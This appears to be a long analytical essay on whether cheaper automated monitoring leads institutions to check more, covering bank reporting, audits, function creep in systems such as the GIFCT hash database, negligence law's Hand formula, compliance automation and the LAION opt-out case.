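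The US government now largely accepts the complaint about volume. In October 2025, a Treasury official warned against "overwhelming the system with noise", and FinCEN (2025) issued guidance with the banking regulators, which NCUA (2025), the credit union regulator, also published. The guidance confirms that a bank need not document its decision not to report something. This matters because an analyst who thinks she has to write a memo to justify not reporting might file the report instead.

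In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a wider reform of banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, under which the programmes would be judged more by their effectiveness. FinCEN said banks would be able to move attention and resources from lower risks to higher ones. In July, the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules, under which its supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures. All of these were still proposals in late October, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

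On Takáts's theory, ignoring isolated failures should reduce over-reporting, because missing a single suspicious payment would be less dangerous for the bank. But penalties have become much larger. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion of penalties in the 2025 financial year, and in August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, a record for a broker-dealer. These penalties are mostly for serious or wilful failures, so a careful bank might not feel threatened, but a nervous one will probably keep over-reporting, especially if software writes the reports.

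### Auditing every transaction

Financial auditors have traditionally tested a sample of a company's transactions, and samples reveal little about rare problems. If an auditor tests 60 randomly chosen payments and finds no errors, she can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than one payment in twenty is wrong. A program that tests every payment removes this uncertainty.

However, the software replaces sampling only for the things it can test. A common test is to match each payment with an order, a delivery note and an invoice. Suppose 2 per cent of the company's million payments fail to match. In a sample of 60, the auditor would expect one or two mismatches and could phone the supplier about each. When the software checks every payment, she has 20,000. She will probably sort them into groups, find explanations for the largest groups and look closely at a sample of the rest. She is still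 sampling, though at a later stage and from a much more suspicious set of payments.

The test can also miss the worst cases. If an employee forges the order, the delivery note and the invoice, the payment will match all three. An auditor who picked that payment as part of a traditional sample and phoned the supplier might have discovered that the supplier did not exist.

In 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK, reviewed how the country's six largest audit firms approved automated tools, including ones that use AI. It found that the firms did not formally measure how the tools affected audit quality. The tools may well have improved it, but the firms in the best position to show that wider coverage had led to better audits had not collected the evidence.

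Takáts thought auditors had much the same incentives as banks. They face penalties for leaving out a transaction that later turns out to matter, but not for mentioning too many. Audit reports and company disclosures had been getting longer, which Takáts took as a possible sign that auditors were over-reporting too. If auditors respond to 20,000 mismatches by passing more of them on to the company's board, the board will have trouble picking out the ones that matter, as investigators do with bank reports.

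### Reading documents for a lawsuit

In a US lawsuit, each side has to hand over the documents the other side is entitled to see. Lawyers and paralegals may have to find these among millions of emails. Unlike the auditors, they often read everything before software could help them, so the software changed how much people could safely leave unread.

Grossman and Cormack (2011) compared reviews in which people read every document with reviews in which software helped choose the documents they read. With the software, people read an average of 1.9 per cent of the documents, and the results could be better than those of the exhaustive reviews.

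It is much less clear whether total review work fell. Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, argues that legal technology has consistently expanded the profession, and cites the economist James Bessen's observation that paralegal employment rose as this kind of software spread. That is weak evidence about document review, because paralegals do many other things and companies were accumulating far more email in the same years, which would have created review work even without the software.

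Chang's comparison with cash machines is also weaker than it looks. After banks installed the machines, the average number of tellers in a branch fell from about 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches grew by 43 per cent. Chang reports that total teller employment rose, but the new branches alone do not explain the rise. For every 100 original branches, these figures imply a fall from about 2,000 tellers to about 1,860, or 7 per cent.

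Chang also cites a review of energy research in which rebounds typically used up 20 to 40 per cent of the expected saving, not counting effects on prices across the economy. If document review behaved like energy use, people would still be doing less of it than before. Employment statistics can't show whether they are. Someone would have to compare the hours of human review in similar lawsuits before and after law firms adopted the software, and allow for growth in the number of documents.

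### What an hour of review finds

Defenders of wide machine coverage can accept all the points about unread flags and still point out that software makes reviewers far more effective. In the example of the million files, reviewers used to find one violation for every 100 files they read, and with the software they find 32.

A flag may take longer to review than a random file, because most random files are obviously fine. If it takes four times as long, the staff can review only 2,500 flags a year, but they still find about 810 violations, compared with 100 from reviewing random files. Reviewing flags loses its advantage only if a flag takes more than 32 times as long.

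When violations are rarer, a larger share of flags are wrong, but reviewing flags has a greater advantage over reviewing the old sample. If only one file in a thousand breaks the rule, 95 per cent of the flags are wrong. Even so, reviewing flags would find about 450 violations a year, while the same number of reviews under the old sample would have found ten.

The backlog is also less alarming than it sounds. Before the institution bought the software, its reviewers left 990,000 files unread each year, and about 9,900 of them were violations. Nobody worried about that backlog because there was no list of it. The reviewers also don't have to take the flags in random order. If the software ranks them better than chance, reviewers can start with the most likely violations and find more than 3,200 violations.

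This is a good reply to anyone who says that wider coverage achieves nothing, but a less good reason to give up random samples. The flags reveal only the kinds of violation that the software can recognise, and people who want to break the rule will look for kinds that it can't. A random sample can turn up violations that nobody thought to look for, and it also shows how common violations are. If a random sample of 10,000 files contained 100 violations, the institution could estimate that there were about 10,000 in total, give or take 2,000.

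Reviewers who read only flagged files would never see the 500 violations that the software misses, and they would not notice if that number grew to 5,000. To detect such an increase, the institution could use 1,000 of its 10,000 reviews to check random files that the software had passed. It would then miss about 320 violations that it would otherwise have found. The random sample would contain one violation or none in a normal year, and about five if the software were missing 5,000.

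## Whether monitoring tools spread to new targets

The company that bought a program to read supplier payments could also use it on staff expense claims, and the four views lead to different predictions about what it will do. If cheap checking leads to more checking, the company will add expense claims soon after the software works. If institutions keep their savings, it will not add them. If law and politics decide, it will add them only after an expenses scandal. If coverage widens without oversight, the software will read every claim, but nobody will follow up most of the flags.

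The economics of adding a new target differ a little from those of checking a larger sample. Suppose a separate system for expense claims would cost $100,000 a year and catch $30,000 of false claims. It would not be worth building. But a company that already monitors another target has the software, people who can run it, and accounts in a form it can read, so adding expense claims might cost only $5,000 a year. The marginal cost of a new target (what it costs to add one more) is low, even though the price of reading each document has not changed, because the company has already paid for most of the system.

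### Function creep

Critics call the spread of a system beyond its original purpose "function creep". Hundreds of publications a year use the term, but *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) was the first paper about the concept itself. Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does.

The important word is "imperceptibly". Many systems acquire new uses, and people often call this innovation. Koops argues that it becomes function creep when the change alters what the system is for and those responsible do not sufficiently acknowledge this, so the discussion it needs does not take place. The company's board would be openly authorising an expansion if it announced that it would start checking expense claims, explained why and heard objections. It would be function creep if an analyst quietly ran the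 claims through the payments software and the results started turning up in performance reviews. Function creep isn't necessarily more harmful than an authorised expansion, but fewer people get a chance to stop it.

The sociologist Gary Marx (2006), in *Soft Surveillance*, used the older term "surveillance creep" for something slightly different. The term covers both the replacement of invasive methods by milder ones and expansion to new areas and users. Marx's example is saliva testing. A urine test for drugs may require somebody to watch, and a blood test requires a needle, but an employer can collect saliva easily and as often as it likes. Saliva also contains evidence of disease and pregnancy, which would interest an employer worried about health costs. A drug test could become a health test without the employee doing anything new.

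Marx lists three things that used to protect people from searches: searching everyone cost too much, the law required a reason for the more invasive searches, and people found such searches offensive. A cheap, painless test weakens the protections of cost and offensiveness. In 2004, police in Truro, Massachusetts, asked every man in the town for a DNA sample to compare with one from a murder scene. A mouth swab made this feasible and fairly inoffensive, but only the murder gave the police a reason to ask.

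### The shared database of terrorist content

The best-documented case of expansion is a database that technology companies use to recognise terrorist images and videos. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, now runs it. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube created the database in December 2016 to find material from the Islamic State (ISIS), according to Just Security's *GIFCT*.

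When a member company finds a terrorist image, it can add a hash of the image to the database. To make the hash, a program shrinks the picture, removes the colour and converts the pattern into a string of 256 ones and zeros. Similar pictures produce similar strings, so other members can find copies even after small edits. Matching images are not removed automatically, and each company decides what to do under its own rules.

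At first the companies accepted only images and videos from organisations on a United Nations sanctions list, which in practice meant mostly al-Qaeda, the Taliban and ISIS. They chose the list because they had no common definition of terrorism (GIFCT, 2021). In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He was not on any UN list, so the companies created a new label for his material and then a procedure for adding footage of later attacks.

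The second expansion was slower. A human rights assessment had reported a widespread view that the database concentrated on Islamist material and neglected white supremacists. GIFCT interviewed all of its members, commissioned papers from outside experts and published the results in July 2021. It then added PDFs of attackers' manifestos and branded terrorist publications, along with web addresses where an outside group had found terrorist content (Digital Watch, *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism expands its database*).

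By Koops's test, the 2021 change was open expansion. GIFCT described it as a change, argued for it publicly and itself raised the danger of "scope creep", pointing out that bomb-making instructions can resemble ordinary advice about fireworks. The 2019 change was much more hurried, but still noticeable. Before the launch, however, the Just Security writer, who worked for the Committee to Protect Journalists, had warned the founding companies that they would find other uses for the database, and was told that it would serve only "extremely limited purposes". Anyone who accepted the original database because of that assurance has a fair complaint, however many consultations came later.

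The rules have widened a good deal. In 2021 the database had four main categories (threats, graphic violence, glorification of attacks, and recruitment or instruction), which applied only to groups on the UN list. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) lists nearly the same categories, but members can now use them for content from other groups too.

Changes in the database's contents are harder to measure. At the end of 2025, it held about 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items, since a single video can have many slightly different copies. Four years after the much-discussed decision to include manifestos and other documents, only about 200 of the items, or one in 2,000, were texts. Material from specific attacks made up about 7 per cent of the database in the 2021 account and 13 per cent of hashes in 2025, though the two figures may not be directly comparable. Four attacks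 supplied 95 per cent of the 2025 attack hashes. The largest group came from a killing in Udaipur, India, which the perpetrators filmed a video about, and the next largest came from Christchurch. The behaviour labels do not identify the group behind an item, so they cannot be used to measure how far the balance has shifted from Islamist to far-right material.

Growth has also slowed. The number of distinct items rose by 38,000 in 2024, according to GIFCT (2025), and then stayed at about 408,000 through 2025. Seven companies joined GIFCT that year, including TikTok and Anthropic, and X (formerly Twitter), a founding member, left. But the number of services connected or connecting to the database fell from 24 to 23, because X dropped off the list and none of the new members was on it yet. GIFCT and its members shared information about 113 violent incidents in 2025. Only two, both stabbings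 that the attackers livestreamed, led to a new label for footage.

In 2020, Just Security published concerns that the same infrastructure would spread to hate speech, false claims about the coronavirus and videos of self-harm. None of these was among the database's categories at the end of 2025. Another concern from that time, that companies could add hashes but never remove them, no longer applies. Members now remove hashes after reviews, and in 2024 they removed enough to reduce the total slightly. Outside scrutiny is still weak, though. Members had given feedback on only about 2 per cent of hashes, and the vast majority of that feedback agreed with the original label.

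One likely route to further expansion is through governments designating new groups as terrorist. In February 2025 the United States designated several drug cartels as terrorist organisations, and Stabile (2025), in *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate*, asked how GIFCT would respond to pressure to cover them. At the end of 2025, GIFCT's rules still did not follow any single government's list.

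The other route is technical. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) describes an industry that is moving from hashes to "signals", which can include web addresses and usernames, and sees possible uses against scams and human trafficking. GIFCT planned to discuss audio, web addresses and mapping users' journeys in 2026. Sharing signals such as usernames would matter more than adding another category of video, because a hash identifies a file, whoever posts it, while a username points to a person who may have done nothing wrong on the platform that receives the warning. But one participant in the discussion that the paper reports thought that not sharing such information probably posed greater human rights risks than sharing it, especially for children.

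Falling costs explain little of this history. Comparing a file with a list of hashes cost about the same the day before the Christchurch attack as the day after. The difference was that a livestreamed massacre spread across the internet and more than 50 governments then joined a campaign against such content. Low cost helps explain why small platforms want the database. One told an industry event in 2019 that it wanted a ready-made list because it could not afford to moderate content itself.

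### Seat belts and swimming pools

Two government programmes look more like the company that extends its payments software to expense claims.

New South Wales, Australia, uses roadside cameras to catch drivers who hold their phones. The cameras photograph the front seats of every passing vehicle, software picks out likely offences, and people review those pictures before anyone gets a fine. In a trial in the first half of 2019, the cameras checked about 8.5 million vehicles and found more than 100,000 drivers using phones illegally. Fines began in March 2020. In July 2024, after the state parliament changed the law, the state began using the same cameras to enforce seat-belt rules as well.

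A picture that shows whether a driver is holding a phone usually also shows whether she is wearing a seat belt, so New South Wales could add seat-belt enforcement without putting a second camera on each road. The extra cost was mostly software, review and paperwork. The neighbouring state of Queensland, which uses the same supplier, had enforced both rules since its programme began in November 2021. New South Wales waited more than two and a half years after Queensland had shown that this worked. The technology was available to both states, so its price can't explain the delay. The seat-belt rule was decades old and the government announced the change in advance, so this was open expansion rather than function creep.

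In 2021, the French tax authority began looking for undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs. A pool raises a house's taxable value, so owners are supposed to declare it. Software compared the photographs with tax records in nine départements, and by August 2022 it had helped find more than 20,000 undeclared pools, worth about €10 million in tax. The authority then extended the search across mainland France. Officials also wanted to look for verandas and other extensions, but they had to make sure the software would not report structures such as dog kennels.

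This example best supports the idea that lower costs cause monitoring to spread. The tax was already due, and the national mapping agency was already taking the photographs for other reasons, but the tax authority had no cheap way to search them. The first results imply about €500 of tax per pool. The other figures here are invented for illustration. If one house in a hundred has an undeclared pool and comparing each house with its records takes €10 of an official's time, finding a pool costs €1,000, twice what it brings in. If software reduces the cost per house to €1, finding a pool costs €100 and the search is clearly worthwhile. Errors would raise the cost, and early press reports suggested there were many, partly because the software mistook solar panels for pools.

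Checking for verandas as well as pools would widen the range of targets, but the purpose would still be to collect property tax. Koops's definition would fit better if, for example, the authority gave the photographs to the police to look for cannabis plants.

### Visas and medical treatment

The US government's review of visa applicants' social media grew much faster than either of these, for reasons that had less to do with software. Interest in applicants' posts increased after the 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California, because one of the two attackers had entered the country on a fiancée visa. In 2017, under the first Trump administration, the State Department began asking for the social media accounts of applicants it selected for extra scrutiny, a group it expected to number about 65,000 a year. In 2019 it extended the question to nearly all applicants, about 15 million people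 a year.

Adding a question to a form costs the government almost nothing, but reading the answers takes a lot of staff time. If officers spent five minutes on each of 15 million applicants, the work would take 1.25 million hours a year, or nearly 700 full-time staff. The government could collect the account names without ever looking at most of them, as it does with many of the reports that banks file.

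The second Trump administration widened the review again. In June 2025 the State Department told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their social media profiles public, and in December it extended this requirement to skilled workers applying for H-1B visas. It also said in August that it was continually reviewing all 55 million people who held valid visas, which extended the review from people seeking to enter the country to people already living there. Axios had reported in March that the department would use AI to look for foreign students who appeared to support Hamas. Spending just five minutes on each visa holder would occupy about 2,500 staff for a year, so continual review of their posts is hardly conceivable without software. Automated checking therefore probably made the latest expansion possible. But the two large expansions in 2017 and 2019 came before today's language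 models, and a change of president prompted them.

Medicare is a milder example, though it affects people who are ill. Doctors have rarely needed approval before treating patients in traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly. The private insurers in Medicare Advantage require this "prior authorisation" much more often. In January 2026, CMS, the agency in charge of both, began a trial in traditional Medicare called WISeR, in which technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments. These include skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. A human clinician must make any decision to refuse a request. The trial covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031.

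CMS had a strong reason to check some of these treatments whatever the price of AI. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, and the agency suspected a lot of waste and fraud. It also avoided paying for the checks in advance by giving the companies a share of the spending that their reviews prevent. The companies therefore earn money when they stop an unnecessary treatment, but also when they stop a necessary one by mistake, unless CMS's quality controls catch the error. Doctors who have to send in records for approval get none of this money, and the agency's calculation doesn't include their compliance costs.

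CMS announced the trial in June 2025, within days of the government announcing that private insurers had pledged to use prior authorisation less. The administration was therefore encouraging private insurers to check less while requiring more checks elsewhere in the system, a combination that a general fall in the price of AI would not produce.

| | Checked before | Added | Who decided | Main trigger |
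|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist-content database | Images and videos from groups on a UN list | Attack footage, manifestos, branded documents, content from other groups | Member companies | The Christchurch attack and pressure from governments |
| New South Wales cameras | Drivers' phone use | Seat belts | State government and parliament | Road deaths |
| French tax software | Swimming pools in nine départements | The rest of mainland France, with house extensions as a further aim | Tax authority | Unpaid tax that had become cheap to find |
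| US visa review | Applicants selected for extra scrutiny | Nearly all applicants, then people who already held visas | State Department under President Trump | Politics, with earlier attacks as a reason |
| Medicare prior authorisation | Few treatments in the traditional programme | Selected treatments in six states | CMS | Spending and suspected fraud |

### Limits that held, and some that did not

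A list of expansions is weak evidence by itself, because people seldom write about systems that don't spread. Some programmes stayed narrow for a long time, and courts or regulators stopped others.

Sweden kept one kind of surveillance within strict limits for more than 30 years. A 1973 law allowed the security service to tap the phones of foreigners who it believed belonged to terrorist organisations and whom Sweden wanted to deport but could not. It usually applied to no more than three people a year. Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022) reports that a parliamentary committee considered extending the law to Swedish citizens after the prime minister, Olof Palme, was murdered in 1986, but decided that this was "out of the question". A second inquiry also refused to extend it in 1989.

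Sweden relaxed the limit after the attacks of September 2001 in the United States and later ones in Madrid and London. A 2007 law let the security service use preventive surveillance much more widely, against terrorism and certain other crimes. Attacks in other countries brought about a change that the murder of Sweden's own prime minister had not. A crisis evidently does not widen surveillance automatically, and what other governments are doing at the time matters.

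Parliament passed the 2007 law openly, but the government defended it by citing the 1973 law and arguing that the new powers were not unprecedented. This is close to what Koops means by a change that nobody properly acknowledges. An expansion can be fully legal and still be function creep if lawmakers approve it believing that little is changing.

Sweden also relaxed safeguards on surveillance without much changing its purpose, which Verfassungsblog treats separately from creep. When the country's signals intelligence agency gained the power to collect data from fibre-optic cables in 2008, the government promised to keep this work strictly separate from policing. In 2013 it let the security service and the national police direct some of the collection. In 2019 it lifted a ban on their receiving intelligence about matters under criminal investigation, but prohibited them from using it in those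 investigations. Each change sounds technical, so it attracts less attention than a new target would.

The Dutch tax authority went further than the French one. In 2011 it contacted drivers of company cars who were exempt from a tax because they had declared that they would drive less than 500 kilometres a year privately. Number-plate cameras had recorded their cars in places that suggested otherwise, such as an IKEA car park on a Sunday. Pekárek, Roosendaal and Sluijs (2013), in *Surveillance as a Service?*, point out that the drivers had not necessarily broken any rule, because the exemption allowed some private trips. The authority presented its calls as a helpful reminder. This fits Koops's definition better than any of the five main cases, since the authority used surveillance records to pick out individuals but described the result as customer service. In 2017 the Dutch Supreme Court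 ruled that the authority had no adequate legal basis for collecting and using number-plate data this way.

A regulator stopped a British scheme sooner. Police put seven number-plate cameras around Royston, a town in Hertfordshire, so that nobody could drive in or out without passing one. They kept records of the number plates for two years, and their stated purposes were as broad as preventing crime and disorder. Three civil liberties groups complained in 2011, and in 2013 the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, found the scheme unlawful.

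Some reuses of old data should be allowed. Pekárek and colleagues also describe a British trial in which the tax office asked credit agencies to check 20,000 people who claimed tax credits, to find those who falsely said they lived alone. The agencies identified 2,000 high-risk cases. After comparing these with its own records, the tax office wrote to 750 people, and more than 300 claims were stopped or changed. That is a success rate of at least 40 per cent, far higher than for most flags in this field. Some claimants may have given up a valid claim because the letter frightened them, but a tax office that gets such results will want to repeat the exercise.

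In 2017 the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, wanted software that would predict from social media and other data whether a foreigner was likely to commit crimes or to contribute to society. More than 50 computer scientists and other experts told the government that no software could do this. In 2018 ICE dropped the requirement for automated prediction but still planned to monitor visitors, by paying people to do it.

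### How much does cost explain?

ICE's decision is evidence against the idea that cheap software creates the wish to monitor, because ICE already wanted to monitor and still wanted to after learning that the software did not exist. The database and the Australian cameras also count against cost as the cause, because their scope changed at times when the cost had not. Cost looks like the main cause only in the French case, and even there nobody has compared France with a similar country that lacked the software.

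Some scholars explain creep without mentioning cost. de Vries (2011), in *Hoe waarschijnlijk is function creep?* ("How likely is function creep?"), argues that creep is inherent in the way policy develops, because governments tend to use existing instruments for purposes nobody originally intended. Innes (2001), in *Control Creep*, attributes the growth of social control to vague fears about security, which the September 2001 attacks intensified. Both explanations would apply equally to paper files. They fit Sweden and the visa programme, where governments took powers they had used on a few people and applied them to many.

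An essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, goes further, arguing that function creep is the normal way algorithmic systems operate because the ability to add functions is one of their core features. This is partly right, since software that can recognise one object in a photograph can usually learn to recognise another. But it doesn't explain why the terrorist-content database, nine years after its launch, still covered only terrorism and violent extremism, though in a much wider sense than its founders had promised.

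Low marginal cost better explains which target comes next than whether there will be one. The Australian cameras were next used to check seat belts, which their pictures already showed, and not worn tyres, which they didn't. French officials thought of verandas because these are visible from the air. An institution looking for something else to check will naturally start with what it can already see. But someone still has to want the check, and anyone with the power to refuse it has to allow it. Police officers could often refuse review of their own body-camera video, while visa applicants have almost no power to refuse checks.

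A better test than collecting more examples would be to take all the monitoring systems that a country's public bodies bought in one year, record the purpose of each, and check five years later what each is used for. This would show what share had spread, which nobody knows. Researchers could also compare systems that already hold data useful for a second purpose with systems that would need new equipment. If both kinds spread at the same rate, marginal cost would matter less than it seems to.

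Such a study should also record how long each system keeps its data. The civil liberties groups that complained about Royston compared its two-year storage of number plates with a Canadian system that deleted its records after 72 hours. A tax office that wants to know where company cars were on Sundays last year can search a two-year archive at very little cost. If the records had been deleted after 72 hours, the office couldn't recover last year's data, and would have to pay to collect new data for that purpose and probably explain why it needed to.

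## Whether cheaper checking creates new duties to check

Suppose the company decides that checking expense claims isn't worth even $5,000 a year. As long as only its own money is at risk, few people have reason to object. But if it skips a cheap check and a customer gets hurt, a court may ask why, and a regulator may require the check from then on. The company would then have to check more, even if it had planned to keep the savings from cheaper checking.

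### Barges and radios

An American court faced this kind of question in *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932). In 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank the last barge in each tow. Other tows on the same coast had received a forecast of the gale and taken shelter. The tugs' owner had not supplied radios, and the crews' own sets didn't work. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable because working radios would have brought the warning in time.

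The owner could point out that only one company on the coast supplied radios. Hand answered that an adequate set was available "at small cost", and that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He didn't need the second point, because one company had already fitted radios, which he thought was enough to show that the others were "too slack". On this reasoning, the first firms to adopt a cheap precaution can raise the legal standard for their competitors.

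Fifteen years later, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) expressed the idea as a formula. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk, 21 hours after its attendant went ashore. If he had been aboard, he could have called nearby tugs to keep it afloat. Hand wrote that liability for skipping a precaution depends on whether B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause.

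Suppose a warehouse stores other people's medicines in a freezer. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance that the freezer will fail unnoticed and spoil $500,000 of stock, so the expected annual loss is $10,000. Paying people to watch the temperature log day and night would cost $50,000 a year, so the formula does not require the warehouse to do it, but it does require monitoring if software can watch the log for $500.

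| Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected loss prevented | Required by the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People watch the log | $50,000 | $10,000 | No |
| Software watches it and is always right | $500 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Software also raises 50 false alarms, at $100 a visit | $5,500 | $10,000 | Yes |
| As above, but staff arrive in time for only 40% of failures | $5,500 | $4,000 | No |

In the last row, the software is as cheap as before, but there is no duty to use it. The burden must be the cost of a usable check, including the visits, and the benefit is only the loss that the check would prevent.

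Elasticity describes a gradual response to a lower price, but a duty of this kind takes effect at a threshold. If a precaution would prevent the whole $10,000 loss, the warehouse may skip it at $10,001 but must take it at $9,999. Once the cost of checking falls far enough, an institution must check even if it would have chosen to keep the savings at any price.

In practice the line is much less sharp. American juries usually decide what a reasonable person would have done, and they do so without reliable values for P and L. Hand also counted burdens other than money. He wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and did not decide whether an attendant had to stay aboard at night. A court could likewise count software that watches every movement of the warehouse's staff as a burden.

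Negligence isn't the test for every institution, either. Aurora's software could review body-camera video cheaply. But someone who sued the city under federal civil rights law for failing to supervise an officer would generally have to show that the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights, which is much harder than showing that it skipped a cheap precaution.

### When compliance costs almost nothing

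Courts add duties one case at a time, while a legislature can create hundreds at once. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, argues that AI will soon make obsolete the common objection that a new rule would cost too much to comply with.

Ohm, a law professor, uses "compliance cost" to mean the work of showing that one follows a rule, such as reading the law, assessing risks and writing reports. It excludes the cost of changing one's conduct. If a law required the warehouse to keep its medicines colder, the yearly report to the regulator would count as a compliance cost, but a new freezer wouldn't.

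Ohm reasons that most compliance work is fairly routine legal work. In controlled experiments, AI has helped law students do typical legal tasks faster and often better, so it should affect compliance sooner than the harder things lawyers do. Ohm also reviews the European Union's AI Act and finds that software could at least partly automate every obligation. Companies have to document their systems, summarise data and train staff, all of which involve producing text or images.

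The share of compliance work that software can do varies widely. Even if it does 90 per cent of a $1 million compliance job for free, the company still pays $100,000, which is a lot for a start-up. Ohm accepts that cybersecurity still needs human experts, and that no software can fully replace a board meeting or a public consultation if the law requires people to talk to one another. He also expects badly drafted rules to be hard to automate.

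The savings may be smaller than the political argument about them suggests. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34 per cent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks, so even perfect automation could save no more than that share. It also cites a working paper which found that the GDPR led about a third of the apps on Google's store to disappear. Cheaper paperwork might have kept some of them in the store, but not an app that made its money from data it could no longer use.

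Ohm wants lawmakers to argue about whether a rule works and whom it favours, without the distraction of compliance costs. He does not conclude that every new rule would be good, and he warns that lawmakers may start writing laws too complex for people to understand, because they expect software to deal with the details.

If AI makes rules cheaper to follow, legislatures could pass more of them, which would be a rebound effect. Suppose a firm has to follow 100 rules, each of which costs $1,000 a year in paperwork. AI cuts this to $100 per rule, and the legislature responds by passing another 900 rules. The firm is back to paying $100,000 a year, and no one who works there has read most of the rules. Ohm has no evidence that legislatures behave this way, and no one seems to have measured how the number of rules changes with the cost of following them.

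He does answer readers who think AI is too unreliable for compliance work. If it makes so many mistakes, he argues, that is a reason to regulate AI more strictly. The argument is clever, but it works only for rules about AI. The unreliability of chatbots doesn't help a bakery that has to fill in new food safety forms.

### The small print on a website

Ohm's one example from the courts is a German dispute about whether software should have to read a website's terms of use. LAION, a non-profit association, built a free dataset of 5.85 billion image links with descriptions, which others have used to train image generators. In the second half of 2021, it downloaded a photographer's picture from a stock photo agency's website to check that the picture matched its description. EU copyright law allows this kind of automated analysis, called text and data mining, unless the owner opts out. For works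 online, the opt-out must be machine-readable. The agency's terms of use banned bots, but the ban was written in ordinary prose.

In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court suggested in passing that prose could count as machine-readable because language models can understand it. The court decided the case in LAION's favour under a separate exception for scientific research. Ohm presents the suggestion as a finding, and as a sign that the law will expect people to use AI for compliance.

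Three months after Ohm's essay came out, the appeal court rejected the photographer's argument about the opt-out. It announced in a press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), that the agency's notice had not been machine-readable and that the research exception also protected LAION. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, the notice prohibited scraping, indexing and caching but did not mention text and data mining. A program would therefore have had to interpret the notice, and the court was not persuaded that any program could do so in 2021.

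Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* explains that the court judged machine readability by the technology available when LAION downloaded the picture. That date may matter more than the result, because a court might well decide differently about a download in 2025. If so, the duty can grow without any change in the law's wording, because each improvement in software adds to the notices that a scraper has to obey.

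Courts elsewhere in Europe have disagreed. One in Amsterdam required an opt-out that automated systems could detect and process in practice, while a Danish one accepted a ban in a policy that anyone could open on the web. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's top court, took a position in between. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, he wrote in a non-binding opinion on a case against Google that terms of use may be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them.

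The photographer has appealed again, to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (CEPIC, *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case*, 2026). The court is due to announce its decision on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The decision may not settle the matter, because in September the court seemed ready to send the case to the EU's top court (Preiss, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, 2026).

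At a hundredth of a cent per reading, checking a notice for each of the dataset's 5.85 billion images would cost $585,000. LAION could have avoided most of this cost by reading each site's terms only once, but someone would still have had to deal with ambiguous terms. Cheaper reading therefore moves work from the website's owner, who could have written a simple instruction for bots, to whoever collects the images.

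Cornelißen also reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a shared signal against AI training in robots.txt, a file websites use to tell crawlers what to avoid. If most websites adopt the signal, the problem could go away, because scrapers will have much less need for a language model to read each site's terms.

### Laws that wait for the software

The LAION case left companies unsure when software had become good enough to create a duty. A legislature could instead pass a rule now that takes effect only when software can do most of the compliance work for less than a set price. O'Keefe and Frazier, who describe themselves as generally on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, call this condition an "automatability trigger".

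They give the example of a law against exporting certain AI models without permission. It would apply to models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that make it much easier for someone without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. At present, companies rely heavily on human experts to test for this, which a small firm may not be able to afford. The law would therefore start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that a tool met these conditions:

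- It can determine whether the law covers a given model.
- It wrongly flags no more than 1 per cent of the models that the law doesn't cover, and misses no more than 1 per cent of those that it does.
- Every firm subject to the law can buy it on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per evaluation.
- It produces a summary that a person can easily review.

The numbers are placeholders, but they show how hard such a trigger would be to operate. To be 95 per cent confident that the tool misses no more than one dangerous model in a hundred, the Secretary would need to see it test about 300 dangerous models without missing any. There may never be that many, so the Secretary would have to rely on artificial test cases or accept much weaker evidence. A company that disliked the decision could challenge it in court.

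The trigger also gives AI companies a reason not to sell the tool, since the law would not apply to them until someone sold it. O'Keefe and Frazier expect the trigger to encourage development instead, because anyone who builds the software would have a market once the law took effect. That seems right for an independent vendor, but the companies that know most about testing AI models are the ones the law would regulate. They could keep their tools to themselves, or charge $11,000 for them to avoid triggering the law.

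O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge a more serious risk, that dangerous models could arrive before the tool does. A trigger protects companies from a law that takes effect too early, but it raises the chance that the law takes effect too late. I expect people who worry mainly about pathogens to reject that tradeoff and people who worry mainly about start-ups to like it.

Some costs and delays would remain after the trigger. Guards have to protect a data centre in person, and some safety tests need human testers. If a law made companies wait six months before releasing a model, no software could shorten the wait. The $10,000 cap in the example covers only the evaluation, so a company that failed it could still lose far more in export sales.

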